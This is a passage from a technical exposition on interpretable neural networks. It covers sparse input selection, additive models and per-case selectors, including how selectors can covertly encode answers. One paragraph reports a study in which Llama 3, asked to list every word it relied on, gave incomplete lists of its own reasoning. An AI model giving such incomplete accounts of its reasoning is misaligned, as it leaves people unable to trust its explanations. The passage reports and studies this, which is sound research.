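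Feng and Simon tested this on two sets of gene data, averaging over 30 random splits into training and test cases. The first task was to predict how much riboflavin a bacterium produces from 4,088 genes measured in 71 experiments. The sparse network used 45 genes on average and had a mean squared error of 0.116. An ordinary network with a ridge penalty used all 4,088 genes and had an error of 0.145, while a linear model with a lasso used 20 genes and had an error of 0.128. The second task was to classify leukaemia samples from 128 patients by 12,625 genes. The sparse network misclassified 14.9% of samples and a lasso model without hidden layers misclassified 14.1%, each using about 44 genes. Selecting genes helped the networks, but their hidden layers offered little improvement over much simpler models.

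The sparse network had a much larger advantage over the linear lasso in a third task, predicting how strongly short protein fragments bind to immune receptors, because binding depends on how the amino acids interact. For the receptor type with the most data, the sparse network had an error of 0.147, against 0.247 for the lasso. It used an average of 154 of the 297 inputs, while the lasso used 107.

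Feng and Simon also proved that the extra error from learning from limited data grows only with the logarithm of the number of available inputs, so going from 100 to 10,000 inputs only doubles that term. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution to the penalised problem. But, as they acknowledge, their algorithm guarantees only a point where small changes bring no first-order improvement.

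### When training finds the right inputs

A network can predict well while using inputs that don't affect the outcome. In one of Feng and Simon's simulations, only 6 of 50 inputs affected the outcome, but a fitted network kept 43. This matters to a doctor who treats the selected genes as causes to investigate, though perhaps not to one who wants only the prediction.

The group lasso tends to keep too many inputs because its penalty grows in direct proportion to the length of each input's row of weights. This shrinks the rows of important inputs too much, and, according to *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization* (Luo and Halabi, 2023), unimportant inputs then enter the model to compensate. Luo and Halabi instead use a penalty that rises steeply near zero and then levels off, so that it penalizes a long row hardly more than a medium one.

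The *adaptive* group lasso trains twice. The first round uses the ordinary group lasso and produces a row ŵ_j for each input. The second charges each input according to that result:

ζ (‖w₁‖/‖ŵ₁‖^γ + … + ‖w_d‖/‖ŵ_d‖^γ)

Here ζ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and γ is now a positive exponent, not a step size. With γ = 2, an input whose first-round row had length 1 is penalized at the normal rate, and one whose row had length 0.1 is penalized at 100 times that rate.

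Dinh and Ho (2020) proved in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* that this method recovers the relevant inputs for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth, S-shaped activation function. Their *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* (2020) extends the proof to deep networks. The probability that exactly the relevant inputs have non-zero rows approaches 1 as the amount of data grows.

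The theorem comes with several conditions:

- The data come from a network with the chosen architecture, plus random noise.
- The activation functions are analytic, a strong form of smoothness that the ReLU lacks because of its corner at zero.
- The inputs vary continuously over a whole region. This rules out yes/no inputs, and also pairs of inputs that are perfectly correlated.
- The number of inputs stays fixed while the number of examples grows.
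- Training finds the best solution to the penalised problem.

The loan network fails two of these conditions because it has ReLUs and yes/no inputs. The leukaemia data, with about 100 times as many genes as patients, are far from the situation described in the fourth. The theorem still shows that correct selection is possible in principle with deep networks, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular selection is correct.

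Dinh and Ho also tested both methods under favourable conditions, using 100 generated data sets, each with 5,000 examples and 50 inputs, 10 of them relevant. They trained networks with three hidden layers. The adaptive method selected exactly the 10 relevant inputs in 63 runs, and the plain group lasso did so in none. The plain version almost always kept the relevant inputs but failed to discard the others, while the adaptive version reliably discarded the irrelevant inputs but sometimes lost relevant ones. An auditor worried about missing an important factor might therefore prefer the plain version, and one who wants a short and trustworthy list might prefer the adaptive version.

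### LassoNet and random gates

Ismael Lemhadri and colleagues tied each input to a single number instead of a row. Their design, *LassoNet* (2019), adds a direct linear connection from the inputs to the output:

F(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d + g(x)

where g is an ordinary network with hidden layers. Training minimises the loss plus λ(|θ₁| + … + |θ_d|), under the constraint that no first-layer weight of input j is larger in size than M|θ_j|. With M = 10 and θ_j = 0.02, for example, that input's weights in g can't exceed 0.2. If θ_j reaches zero, all of them must be zero, and the input disappears from both parts.

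M controls how far the hidden layers can depart from the linear model. At M = 0, the hidden layers receive no input and only the linear part remains. As M grows without limit, the constraint disappears and the result is an ordinary network. Training a series of networks, from many inputs to few, takes about as much computation as training one, so a developer can compare input lists of several lengths before choosing one.

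Under this constraint, the hidden layers can use an input only if it also has a slope in the linear part. Body temperature, for instance, may signal danger when it is either high or low, with no overall trend. LassoNet can still use it, but only by giving it a slope in the linear part and cancelling that slope in the hidden layers. Having two parts also makes the network's internal workings harder to study. *Sparse and geometry-aware generalisation of the mutual information for joint discriminative clustering* (2023), which adapts the design to grouping unlabelled data, notes that the hidden layers give an incomplete representation because some information bypasses them. A newer variant, *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026), keeps the same constraint and aims to make the selection of inputs more stable.

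Yamada and colleagues, in *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2020), returned to the count itself. They multiply each input by a gate

z_j = max(0, min(1, μ_j + ε_j))

where training adjusts μ_j, and ε_j is fresh random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Because of the noise, each gate has a probability of being open, and this probability changes smoothly with μ_j. The penalty is λ times the expected number of open gates:

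λ (Φ(μ₁/σ) + … + Φ(μ_d/σ))

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If σ is 0.5, a gate with μ_j = 0.5 is open 84% of the time, and one with μ_j = −0.5 only 16%. After training, the developer switches off the noise, so every gate with μ_j at or below zero stays closed. The penalty depends on the gates and not on the size of the weights, so an important input can keep large weights without increasing the penalty.

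### How the methods compare

Simulations with known answers show whether a method finds the right inputs, but their functions and noise are usually simpler than real ones. In *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, Cherepanova and colleagues (2023) added unnecessary inputs to real data sets. These were pure noise, corrupted copies of the original inputs, or products of the original inputs. They selected inputs with each method, trained a new network on the selection, and measured how well it predicted. Their own method, Deep Lasso, penalises inputs according to how strongly small changes in them affect the loss. It beat classical methods on the harder problems, where the added inputs were corrupted copies or products.

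The benchmark scores methods on how well they predict, which is sensible for choosing a method but can hide a problem for auditors. A slightly corrupted copy of income may predict almost as well as income itself, but only the real income figure matches the bank's records.

Tan, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, raise a more basic objection. Selection methods generally assume that a few strong inputs carry the signal, but in practice many inputs may have weak effects and matter mainly in combination. Their method, DeepIn, puts a square matrix B in front of the network:

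F(x) = g(Bx)

Each row of B defines a weighted sum of inputs, and each column contains the weights of one input. DeepIn applies group-lasso penalties to both the rows and the columns. The network loses a weighted sum when a row becomes zero and an input when a column becomes zero. A third penalty shrinks g to match.

In one simulation with 200 uncorrelated inputs, DeepIn found 96% of the relevant inputs and wrongly kept 1% of the irrelevant ones. LassoNet found 86% and wrongly kept 21%, and Luo and Halabi's method found 93% and wrongly kept 38%. Tan and colleagues built this test around five weighted sums, the kind of structure DeepIn looks for, so it favours their method. The real data sets are a fairer test. The table gives averages over ten runs, with relative squared error for the first two tasks and the share of wrong classifications for the images:

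| Task | Inputs available | DeepIn: inputs, error | LassoNet: inputs, error | Ordinary network: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive score from genes | 192 | 139, 0.416 | 163, 0.610 | 0.431 |
| Comments on blog posts | 280 | 31, 0.363 | 33, 0.492 | 0.424 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 457, 2.7% | 413, 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Items of clothing | 784 | 716, 10.8% | 541, 15.9% | 11.3% |

DeepIn predicted best on all four tasks, though on the gene data its small advantage over a network with no input selection was well within the variation between runs. LassoNet did worse than the network with no selection. These results support the objection to relying on a few strong inputs. They don't make DeepIn a good way to get short lists, because it selected few enough inputs for a person to reasonably review only on the blog task.

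The gene selection was also unstable. Each run kept about 139 genes on average, but only 64 were selected in every run. Tan and colleagues developed a significance test for selected inputs, which is rare for neural networks, and 14 of these 64 genes had a p-value above 0.05, including three with a p-value of 1. A gene can therefore be selected in every run without statistical evidence that it matters. The 192 genes had been chosen from 48,157 by a preliminary screening that rates genes by their individual association with the outcome, which may discard genes that matter only in combination.

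DeepIn also weakens one benefit of selecting inputs, which is that they keep their familiar names. The blog network uses 11 weighted sums of 31 inputs, and these sums need not correspond to anything a reader would recognise.

### Few inputs can still combine in complicated ways

Even a correct list of ten inputs doesn't show what a network does with them. In the simulation where Feng and Simon's network kept 43 inputs, the correct answer was a sum of six curves, one for each relevant input. The network didn't reproduce this structure. Some of its hidden units combined 36 inputs, and others combined all 43. To make the combination readable as well, a designer has to restrict the network's architecture.

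An additive network passes each input through its own small network and adds up the results. It is a neural version of the additive models that Caruana and colleagues used to predict pneumonia risk, so a reader can again check each input's contribution as a separate curve.

Additive models can sometimes replace a network that looks more complicated. This scorecard, for example, reproduces all sixteen of the loan network's decisions:

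| Advantage | Points |
|---|---|
| High income | 2 |
| No missed payment | 2 |
| Long employment | 1 |
| Home outside the postcode | 1 |

The bank approves anyone with at least four points. The scorecard uses all four inputs, so it is clear only because it combines them in a simple way. It also makes the role of the postcode obvious, which was not the case with the weights or the hidden units. But no additive score with a single cut-off can reproduce a rule such as "approve if exactly one of these two things is true", because whether each input counts for or against approval depends on the other.

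Ledent and Liu (2025), in *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantees*, combine additivity with selection. Their model, SparXnet, has K paths, and each path k computes a curve f_k from a weighted average of all d inputs:

F(x) = β + θ₁f₁(W₁·x) + … + θ_K f_K(W_K·x)

The weights in each W_k are positive and add up to 1. The model computes them with a softmax, a formula that turns any list of numbers into such shares:

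W_k,u = exp(w_k,u/τ) / (exp(w_k,1/τ) + … + exp(w_k,d/τ))

At a high "temperature" τ, the shares are nearly equal. As τ falls, the largest share approaches 1 and the others approach 0, until the path in effect uses a single input. In one experiment, Ledent and Liu started with a high temperature, to avoid choosing an input too early, and gradually lowered it to 1% of its initial value. With one real input and two noise inputs, the real input ended up with a share of 0.9999995.

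They proved that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to K, apart from logarithmic terms, and only logarithmically with d. It doesn't depend on the size of the small networks, as long as their curves have limited steepness. This works because functions of limited steepness can't be very complicated when they take only one input, but the number of examples needed to learn them grows exponentially with the number of inputs they combine.

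Ledent and Liu compared SparXnet with other models on six real data sets. The scores below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. XGBoost is a widely used method that combines many decision trees.

| Data set | SparXnet | Ordinary network | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.899 | 0.887 | 0.854 | 0.924 |
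| Breast cancer | 0.989 | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Credit risk | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.851 | 0.949 |
| Customer churn | 0.832 | 0.754 | 0.837 | 0.838 |
| Heart disease | 0.853 | 0.874 | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| Recidivism | 0.703 | 0.668 | 0.716 | 0.715 |

SparXnet beat the ordinary network on five of the six data sets, so restricting the combination didn't generally hurt. But logistic regression, a weighted sum that is older and at least as easy to read, beat SparXnet on four. Ledent and Liu write that SparXnet ranks among the top three on every data set, but it is fourth on heart disease in their results. They also tested an earlier additive network without selection, which scored only 0.546 on heart disease and 0.645 on breast cancer. Such a network can represent anything logistic regression can, so these low scores are probably due more to poor training than to a limit of additive models.

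The softmax doesn't always select a single input. When it doesn't, a path mixes several inputs, and its curve no longer shows the effect of any single one. Two paths can also select the same input, which leaves fewer than K inputs on the list. An auditor should therefore check the softmax shares before reading the curves.

A curve can be accurate and easy to read without showing what causes the outcome, as with asthma in the pneumonia records. On the credit data, SparXnet selected the loan's interest rate, and its curve showed a very high risk of default at rates above 20%. Lenders usually charge more when they already consider a borrower risky, so the rate may partly reflect the lender's earlier judgement.

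### Curves of weighted sums

Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues worked on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, where regulators expect the relationships in a model to agree with business knowledge. Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models*, allow each curve to take a weighted sum of several inputs:

F(x) = μ + γ₁h₁(β₁·x) + … + γ_K h_K(β_K·x)

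Each h_k is a small network with one input and one output. Lasso penalties on the weights β_k and γ_k leave few inputs in each sum and few curves in the model. A reader gets two plots for each curve, one of its shape and one of the weights on its inputs.

With enough curves, this form can approximate any reasonably well-behaved function, including the interactions that a purely additive model misses. For example, the product of two inputs is a difference of two squares:

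x₃x₄ = ¼(x₃ + x₄)² − ¼(x₃ − x₄)²

Vaughan and colleagues tested this with six inputs, one of them irrelevant, and an outcome that contained a linear term, two squared terms and the product x₃x₄. Of the 20 curves available, the trained network used five: a straight line for the linear term, a parabola for each squared term, and two parabolas that together formed the product. Its mean squared error was 0.0028, close to the unavoidable error of 0.0025 due to noise.

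The fit was excellent, but a reader would have to know the identity above to recognise that an upward and a downward parabola together represent the product of the two inputs. Vaughan and colleagues distinguish explaining what the model computes from recovering how the data arose. Their design always makes the explanation possible, but they point out that a user working with real data can never know how far the model has recovered the process that produced the data.

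### Hidden units with at most three inputs

The strictest of these designs is meant to make every hidden unit readable. Mirkes calls a network *logically transparent* if no unit has more than three inputs, every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and every unit outputs only 1 or −1. Such a unit can be put into words, such as "at least two of these three statements are true". To produce such a network, pruning repeatedly removes the least important connection from the units with the most connections, then removes superfluous units and connections, and finally rounds the remaining weights, with retraining after each change.

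Mirkes applied this to 31 US presidential elections, from 1860 to 1980. For each election, the data contained yes/no answers to 12 questions about matters such as recession, scandal and the candidates' charisma, and the network had to predict whether the party in power would win. It started with two hidden layers of ten units each. One pruned network had only three units, which Mirkes translated into this rule:

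- Government is inadequate if at least two of these are true: there was a serious contest for the ruling party's nomination, the election year was a time of recession, the president made no major policy changes.
- Politics is unstable if at least two of these are true: a third party was prominent, there was a serious contest for the ruling party's nomination, there was major social unrest.
- The opposition wins if government is inadequate or politics is unstable.

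Anyone can apply this rule by hand. Mirkes named its hidden units after looking at the connections, but the training does not require a unit to match a concept that people already have.

Another pruned network, trained on the same data, follows a different rule. It predicts an opposition win if at least two of these are true: there is a prominent third party, there was a nomination contest, there were no major policy changes. It also predicts one if at least two of these are true: the ruling party's candidate is not the sitting president, economic growth is low, there is major social unrest. This rule doesn't use recession, which the first rule does, but it uses two questions that the first doesn't. The two rules use seven questions in total and agree on 98 of the 128 possible combinations of answers. Only the second rule predicts an opposition win in 19 of the remaining cases, and only the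 first does in the other 11.

Mirkes considers it useful to have several rules, because researchers can collect new data where the rules disagree and discard the ones that fail. This is good advice for laboratory work, but researchers can't arrange a presidential election with a particular combination of answers. Thirty-one elections are too few to settle which questions matter, and such clear rules can make the choice of questions look more certain than it is.

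Putting a network into words can also introduce mistakes. A third network uses a single unit with five inputs, so it isn't logically transparent, but Mirkes still gives a verbal rule for it: the party in power wins if at least two of the following are present: a prominent third party, a nomination contest, a recession, or social unrest. All four count against the party in power in the first rule, and all but recession, which is left out, do in the second, so the wording presumably names the wrong winner. A reader can notice this because the inputs are familiar and the rule is short, but a similar mistake in a description of 45 genes would be much harder to catch.

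## Choosing different inputs for each case

The methods in the previous section choose one list of inputs and use it for every case. This suits gene measurements, where each input always means the same thing. It doesn't suit text, where the fortieth word of one review is unrelated to the fortieth word of another, or photographs, where an animal can appear in any corner. A fixed list can also be unsuitable for data in tables. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging helps to predict the risk of death. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A fixed list would have to include both images for every patient.

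The loan network has the same problem on a small scale. Income and payment record determine the decision for eight of the sixteen applicants, but a fixed list must include all four inputs to get every decision right. A per-case selection could show just two inputs for those eight and more for the rest. As *The Explanation Game* (2020) points out, an input that is irrelevant in one case can matter in another. However, a small table then no longer covers the system's whole behaviour.

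### A selector and a predictor

Most per-case systems consist of two networks. A selector reads the whole case and outputs a mask s, which has a 1 for each input to show and a 0 for each input to hide. A predictor receives only the inputs that the selector shows and produces the decision. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

average of [ log p(correct answer | inputs shown) − λ × (number of inputs shown) ]

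The first term rewards accurate predictions and the second rewards short selections. The second is much like the penalty on inputs in global selection, except that it applies to each case separately.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced this arrangement for text. They called the selected words a rationale and wanted it to be short, to consist of phrases, and to lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text. Their system minimises

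(prediction error)² + λ₁ (z₁ + z₂ + … ) + λ₂ (|z₂ − z₁| + |z₃ − z₂| + …)

where z_t is 1 if the selector picks word t. The last part charges for every switch between picking and skipping. With λ₂ = 2λ₁, the ratio they used for beer reviews, five adjacent words in the middle of a review cost 9λ₁ and five scattered words cost 25λ₁.

The beer reviews averaged 145 words and came with separate ratings for aspects such as appearance and smell. The system learned from the reviews and ratings alone; nobody marked the important words. Lei and colleagues checked the selections on 994 reviews in which annotators had labelled each sentence by aspect. The table gives the share of selected words that came from sentences about the right aspect. The attention model weights words instead of selecting them, and the linear model scores single words and word pairs.

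| Aspect | Share of text selected | Selector and predictor | Attention model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 13–14% | 96.3% | 80.6% | 38.3% |
| Smell | 7% | 95.1% | 88.4% | 21.6% |
| Palate | 7% | 80.2% | 65.3% | 24.9% |

When the system was trained to predict all the ratings together, its error came close to that of a network given the full text, even when it selected few words. These are good results for a system whose training didn't show it which words to select. But the check on the selected words is fairly lenient, since any word in the right sentence counts as correct.

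### Training through a yes/no choice

As with counting inputs, a yes/no choice has no slope for training to follow, and a review of 145 words has far too many possible selections (about 4 × 10⁴³) to try them all. Lei and colleagues made the selector output probabilities and used an identity for the slope of the expected cost:

slope of average cost = average of [ cost(z) × slope of log p(z) ]

The right-hand side can be computed without differentiating through the choice of inputs. The training procedure samples a few rationales, computes the loss for each, and adjusts the selector to make those with lower loss more likely. Because there are so many possible rationales, a few samples give a noisy estimate of the gradient, and *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) describes this high variance as a weakness of the method.

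*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) reduces the noise with a third network, a baseline that receives all the inputs. Training subtracts the baseline's score from the predictor's. A poor prediction is weak evidence against the selection if the case is hard even with every input visible. The subtraction accounts for this without changing which selection is best. INVASE decides whether to select each input with a separate random draw, so it can select two inputs for one patient and nine for another.

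Another solution is to soften the choice during training. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, did this in a method called L2X. The selector gives each input i a probability p_i, and training adds random noise G_i and applies a softmax with temperature τ:

C_i = exp((log p_i + G_i)/τ) / (exp((log p_1 + G_1)/τ) + … + exp((log p_d + G_d)/τ))

Suppose three inputs have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the noise is 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3. At τ = 1 their shares are 0.37, 0.54 and 0.09. At τ = 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used, they are 0.02, 0.98 and almost 0. The second input now has nearly the whole share, but the shares still have a slope. L2X makes k such draws and keeps each input's largest share, so the user sets the number of inputs in advance. For rationales, Bastings and colleagues later drew the mask from another distribution with usable slopes, and according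 to *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022) this improved performance.

Unlike the rationale system, L2X explains an already trained model. It aims to select the k inputs that have the most mutual information with the model's output, meaning those that most reduce uncertainty about that output. This quantity cannot be computed directly for a large model, but the average log score of any predictor that receives only the selected inputs gives a lower bound on it, up to a constant. L2X trains a selector and a predictor to raise this bound. Its objective is therefore nearly the same as in the other methods, and *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) fits L2X and two other methods into one statistical framework.

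Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a network that classifies film reviews averaging 231 words. When the network received only the ten words that L2X had picked, its classification stayed the same for over 90% of reviews. People who read only those ten words agreed with the network's classification 84.4% of the time, slightly more often than people who read the whole review (83.3%). For images of the digits 3 and 8, four of 49 patches were enough to preserve the classification in 95.8% of cases.

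### How the choice can give away the answer

The selector reads the whole case, and its choice of inputs can carry information that the inputs themselves lack. Suppose a bank trains a selector and a predictor to imitate the loan network while showing as few inputs as possible. The selector could learn to work out the decision from all four inputs, show employment if the answer is "approve", and show postcode if it is "refuse". The predictor then only has to register which input arrived:

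| Input shown | Predictor's decision | Approvals among all applicants with that value |
|---|---|---|
| Employment: long | approve | 4 of 8 |
| Employment: not long | approve | 2 of 8 |
| Postcode: inside | refuse | 2 of 8 |
| Postcode: outside | refuse | 4 of 8 |

The predictor classifies all sixteen applicants correctly from one input each. Yet none of the four values makes approval more likely than refusal. Someone who had only the values, without knowing why the selector had picked them, could do no better than refuse everyone, which is right for ten of the sixteen. The bank's log would also list "employment" as the reason for approving an applicant without long employment.

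Training favours this arrangement because it makes no errors and its penalty is only λ per applicant, compared with 4λ for showing all four inputs. Showing no inputs for refusals would reduce the penalty further. Jethani and colleagues proved that this problem is general when the selector and the predictor are trained together. If the inputs fully determine the class and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the best solution shows at most one input in any case. If the inputs leave the class uncertain, different combinations of inputs can stand for different probabilities, and d inputs provide 2ᵈ combinations.

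In a test on real images, L2X also learned to classify handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy while showing the predictor only one of each image's 784 pixels. The brightness of one pixel is not enough to tell ten digits apart, so the predictor must have inferred the digit from the pixel's position.

### Testing the values by themselves

To detect encoded answers, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X. In each training case, a coin toss for each input decides whether EVAL-X receives it. Because the resulting sets are unrelated to the answer, EVAL-X can learn only from the inputs' values. It then predicts the answer from the inputs a selector chooses, replacing the predictor that was trained with the selector. Training a new predictor on the selector's choices would not test for encoding, because that predictor could learn the same code.

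Their remedy, REAL-X, builds this into training. The predictor learns from random sets only, and the selector learns to pick inputs that help this predictor. The results on handwritten digits were:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| Joint training, otherwise like REAL-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
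| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so L2X's pixels were almost useless. L2X selected a single pixel partly because Jethani and colleagues tuned each method to use the fewest inputs that kept accuracy within 5% of that of a network with all the pixels (97.8%). This rule favours a selector that encodes the answer, even though it seems sensible for finding short explanations. The third row shows that separating the predictor from the selector made the difference, since the rest of the training was similar.

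The same thing happened with chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X reached 75.0% accuracy with its own predictor but 54.0% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, and the next best method's was 2.29. The radiologists' ranking is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on another trained model.

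### Inputs that switch other inputs on

A plausible selection can also leave out an important input. In the chest-pain example, a selector could use the troponin level to choose between showing the heart image and the X-ray, but never show the troponin level. Either image would be relevant, but the doctor wouldn't learn why the system had chosen it.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, found a definition that covers this case as well as the single pixel. A selection encodes if the choice of inputs v adds information about the answer y beyond their values a:

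P(y | x_v = a, and the selector chose v) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

In the loan example, the chance of approval is 1/2 given long employment, but 1 given both long employment and the selector's choice to show it. A global selection shows the same inputs in every case, so the choice carries no information and never encodes in this sense.

One of their examples has three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The answer equals a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, in each case with probability 0.9. A selector that shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0 lets its predictor be right 90% of the time with one input. But someone who knows only the value of a can be right just 70% of the time. The other 20 percentage points come from c, which the selector uses but never shows.

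EVAL-X doesn't always detect this. Its best possible score goes to a non-encoding selection, but when the number of inputs is limited, an encoding selection can score higher than a non-encoding one. The average log probability (higher is better) is −0.44 for the selector that hides c and −0.61 for one that always shows a. Puli and colleagues therefore developed STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for the information carried by the choice of inputs. They proved that, with a large enough penalty, every encoding selection scores below every non-encoding one.

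One test of this used pictures made of four patches, two with a colour and two with a cat or dog. The colour determined which animal gave the correct label. Showing only the relevant animal scored −0.41 on EVAL-X, better than the −0.61 for always showing the same patch. On STRIPE-X, showing only the relevant animal scored −0.87, worse than the −0.61 for always showing the same patch. Guessing scores −0.69, so a STRIPE-X score below that is a warning sign.

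REAL-X failed this test. When it could show only one patch, it selected the relevant animal in every picture and left out the colour. In Jethani and colleagues' simulations, where it could show several inputs, REAL-X always included the switching input, while the other methods did so between 24% and 62% of the time. It also included more irrelevant inputs (up to 10.7% of its selections, against at most 3.1% for INVASE). A very short explanation may therefore be too short to include both the relevant input and the input that makes it relevant.

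Selected words can also match the answer for the wrong reason. Puli and colleagues imagine a review that describes the writer's day as terrible and the film as "not great". A selector with access to the whole review could classify it as negative and select "terrible", which signals a bad review more clearly but describes the day. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports a related weakness in EVAL-X. On film reviews, explanations deliberately built from ten word fragments associated with the predicted label reached 83.7% accuracy, above the cut-off meant to expose encoding. The possibility of misleading selections also weakens the human evidence from the L2X experiment. People agreed with the network more often after reading ten words than after reading the whole review, possibly because the selector left out the words that pointed the other way.

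Large language models can encode when they explain themselves. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3, a model from 2024, short reviews with one adjective for the writer's day and one for the film. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the adjectives. The prompt told the model to list every word it relied on. In over 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which one applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78. Newer models may do better, but the test shows that a model asked for a complete list may not give one.

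In practice, STRIPE-X relies on trained models to estimate the probabilities. If the estimates are wrong, a large penalty can give a bad score to a selection that involves no encoding. Encoding remains a concern in current research. *Hide&Seek* (2026) lists information leakage among the problems of earlier methods and offers a per-case selector that can be trained end to end with ordinary gradient methods. It still trains selection and prediction jointly under one objective, so its selections are worth testing independently.

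### Restricting what the choice can depend on

Tests like these find encoding after training. Afchar and Hennequin (2020), in *Making Neural Networks Interpretable with Attribution*, instead limited the opportunity for it in the network's design. They worked at the music service Deezer, where a listener may skip a song out of dislike or while exploring the catalogue. People first divide the inputs into groups, such as a song's musical features and the listener's past behaviour. Each small network, or expert, receives one group or a combination of groups, and the output is a weighted average:

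F(x) = (α₁f₁ + … + α_H f_H) / (α₁ + … + α_H)

Each expert's prediction f and weight α depend only on that expert's inputs. The listener's history, for example, can't raise the weight of an expert that receives only musical features. Experts with few inputs also have priority, since a confident one reduces the weight of every expert that uses the same inputs plus others.

This blocks the most direct form of encoding, but an expert's share of the decision still depends on how confident the others are, because its weight is divided by the sum of the weights. People must also choose sensible groups of inputs beforehand, because the number of possible groups doubles with every input.

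### A second selector that tries to mislead

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, test the predictor with a hostile selector during training. One selector, Merlin, is trained to show the predictor, Arthur, parts of the input that lead it to the correct class. The hostile selector, Morgana, is trained to show parts that lead Arthur to the wrong one. The names Merlin and Arthur come from a type of interactive proof in computer science. Arthur isn't told which selector sent a part, and can answer "don't know".

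Suppose images of boats and islands all contain sea and sky. Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could agree on a code in which sea means "boat" and sky means "island". Morgana can defeat this code by showing the sky from a picture of a boat. To avoid such errors, Arthur must answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, and Merlin must show something that appears in only one class, such as the boat itself. The code in the loan example would fail too, because Morgana could show employment for any refused applicant and the predictor would approve.

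On test data, completeness is the share of cases in which Arthur gives the right class for Merlin's selection, and soundness is the share in which Morgana fails to make him give a wrong one. Wäldchen and colleagues used these measures to derive a guarantee about how much information the selected parts contain. In the simplest version, ε is the share of cases where Merlin fails to get the right class from Arthur or Morgana gets a wrong one, with the best possible Arthur and the strongest possible Morgana. After removing at most a share ε of the cases, everything Merlin shows in the rest identifies the class with certainty.

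The removed cases can matter a lot even when ε is small. Wäldchen and colleagues describe a collection of fourteen images with six different fish and six different fruits. The first class has one image of each fish and one image of all the fruits together. The second has one image of each fruit and one image of all the fish together. Merlin can use fish for the first class and fruit for the second. This works for every image except the two that show six objects, so ε is 1/7. But each individual fish or fruit appears once in each class, so over the whole collection, seeing one doesn't help identify the class.

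The more general guarantee includes a number that measures this kind of imbalance, which is 6 in the example. This number is hard to calculate for complex data, and its known upper limit, the number of possible selections in one case, can be enormous. The guarantee also depends on how good the trained Morgana is compared with Merlin, since a weak opponent would make a bad code appear sound. The theory covers only two classes, and the experiments use two small data sets. The guarantee is still an advance on judging selections by accuracy alone, because it neither assumes that the inputs are independent nor needs a model of how the data arose.

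### Networks that give a sufficient reason

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) combine the selector and predictor in one network that outputs a decision and a score between 0 and 1 for each input. Inputs that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. This explanation should be a sufficient reason, meaning a set of inputs whose values fix the decision whatever the other inputs are.

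Each training step runs the network twice. The first run uses the complete case and produces a decision and an explanation. The second keeps the inputs in the explanation, replaces the others, and checks whether the decision stays the same. Training minimises

prediction loss + λ × (loss from a changed decision) + ξ × (sum of the scores)

The developer can replace the other inputs with a fixed value, such as zero or a token that marks a missing word, or with random values. In the most demanding version, the training procedure searches for small changes to these inputs that make the network's prediction worse.

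The table gives average results. "Decision kept" is the share of test cases in which the decision stayed the same after the replacement. The last column compares accuracy with that of an ordinary network. The SNLI task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Task | Replacement | Inputs in explanation | Decision kept | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | worst small changes | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15% |
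| Handwritten digits | random values | 0.65% | 99.1% | +0.36% |
| Handwritten digits | zeros | 23.7% | 96.5% | −1.26% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | worst small changes | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96% |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | worst small changes | 0.46% | 80.9% | −4.7% |
| Film reviews | missing-word token | 29.0% | 98.1% | −0.89% |
| Film reviews | random words | 49.7% | 95.7% | −0.87% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | missing-word token | 39% | 95.9% | −0.32% |
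| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | random words | 53.7% | 95.4% | −0.61% |

Training takes about twice as much computation as usual, and more if it includes the search for harmful changes. The trained network then produces an explanation almost instantly, while methods that search for one after training took about 2 to 4.5 minutes per image on ImageNet. However, those methods explained ordinary networks, which this method can't do because it replaces the network with one trained to depend on fewer inputs.

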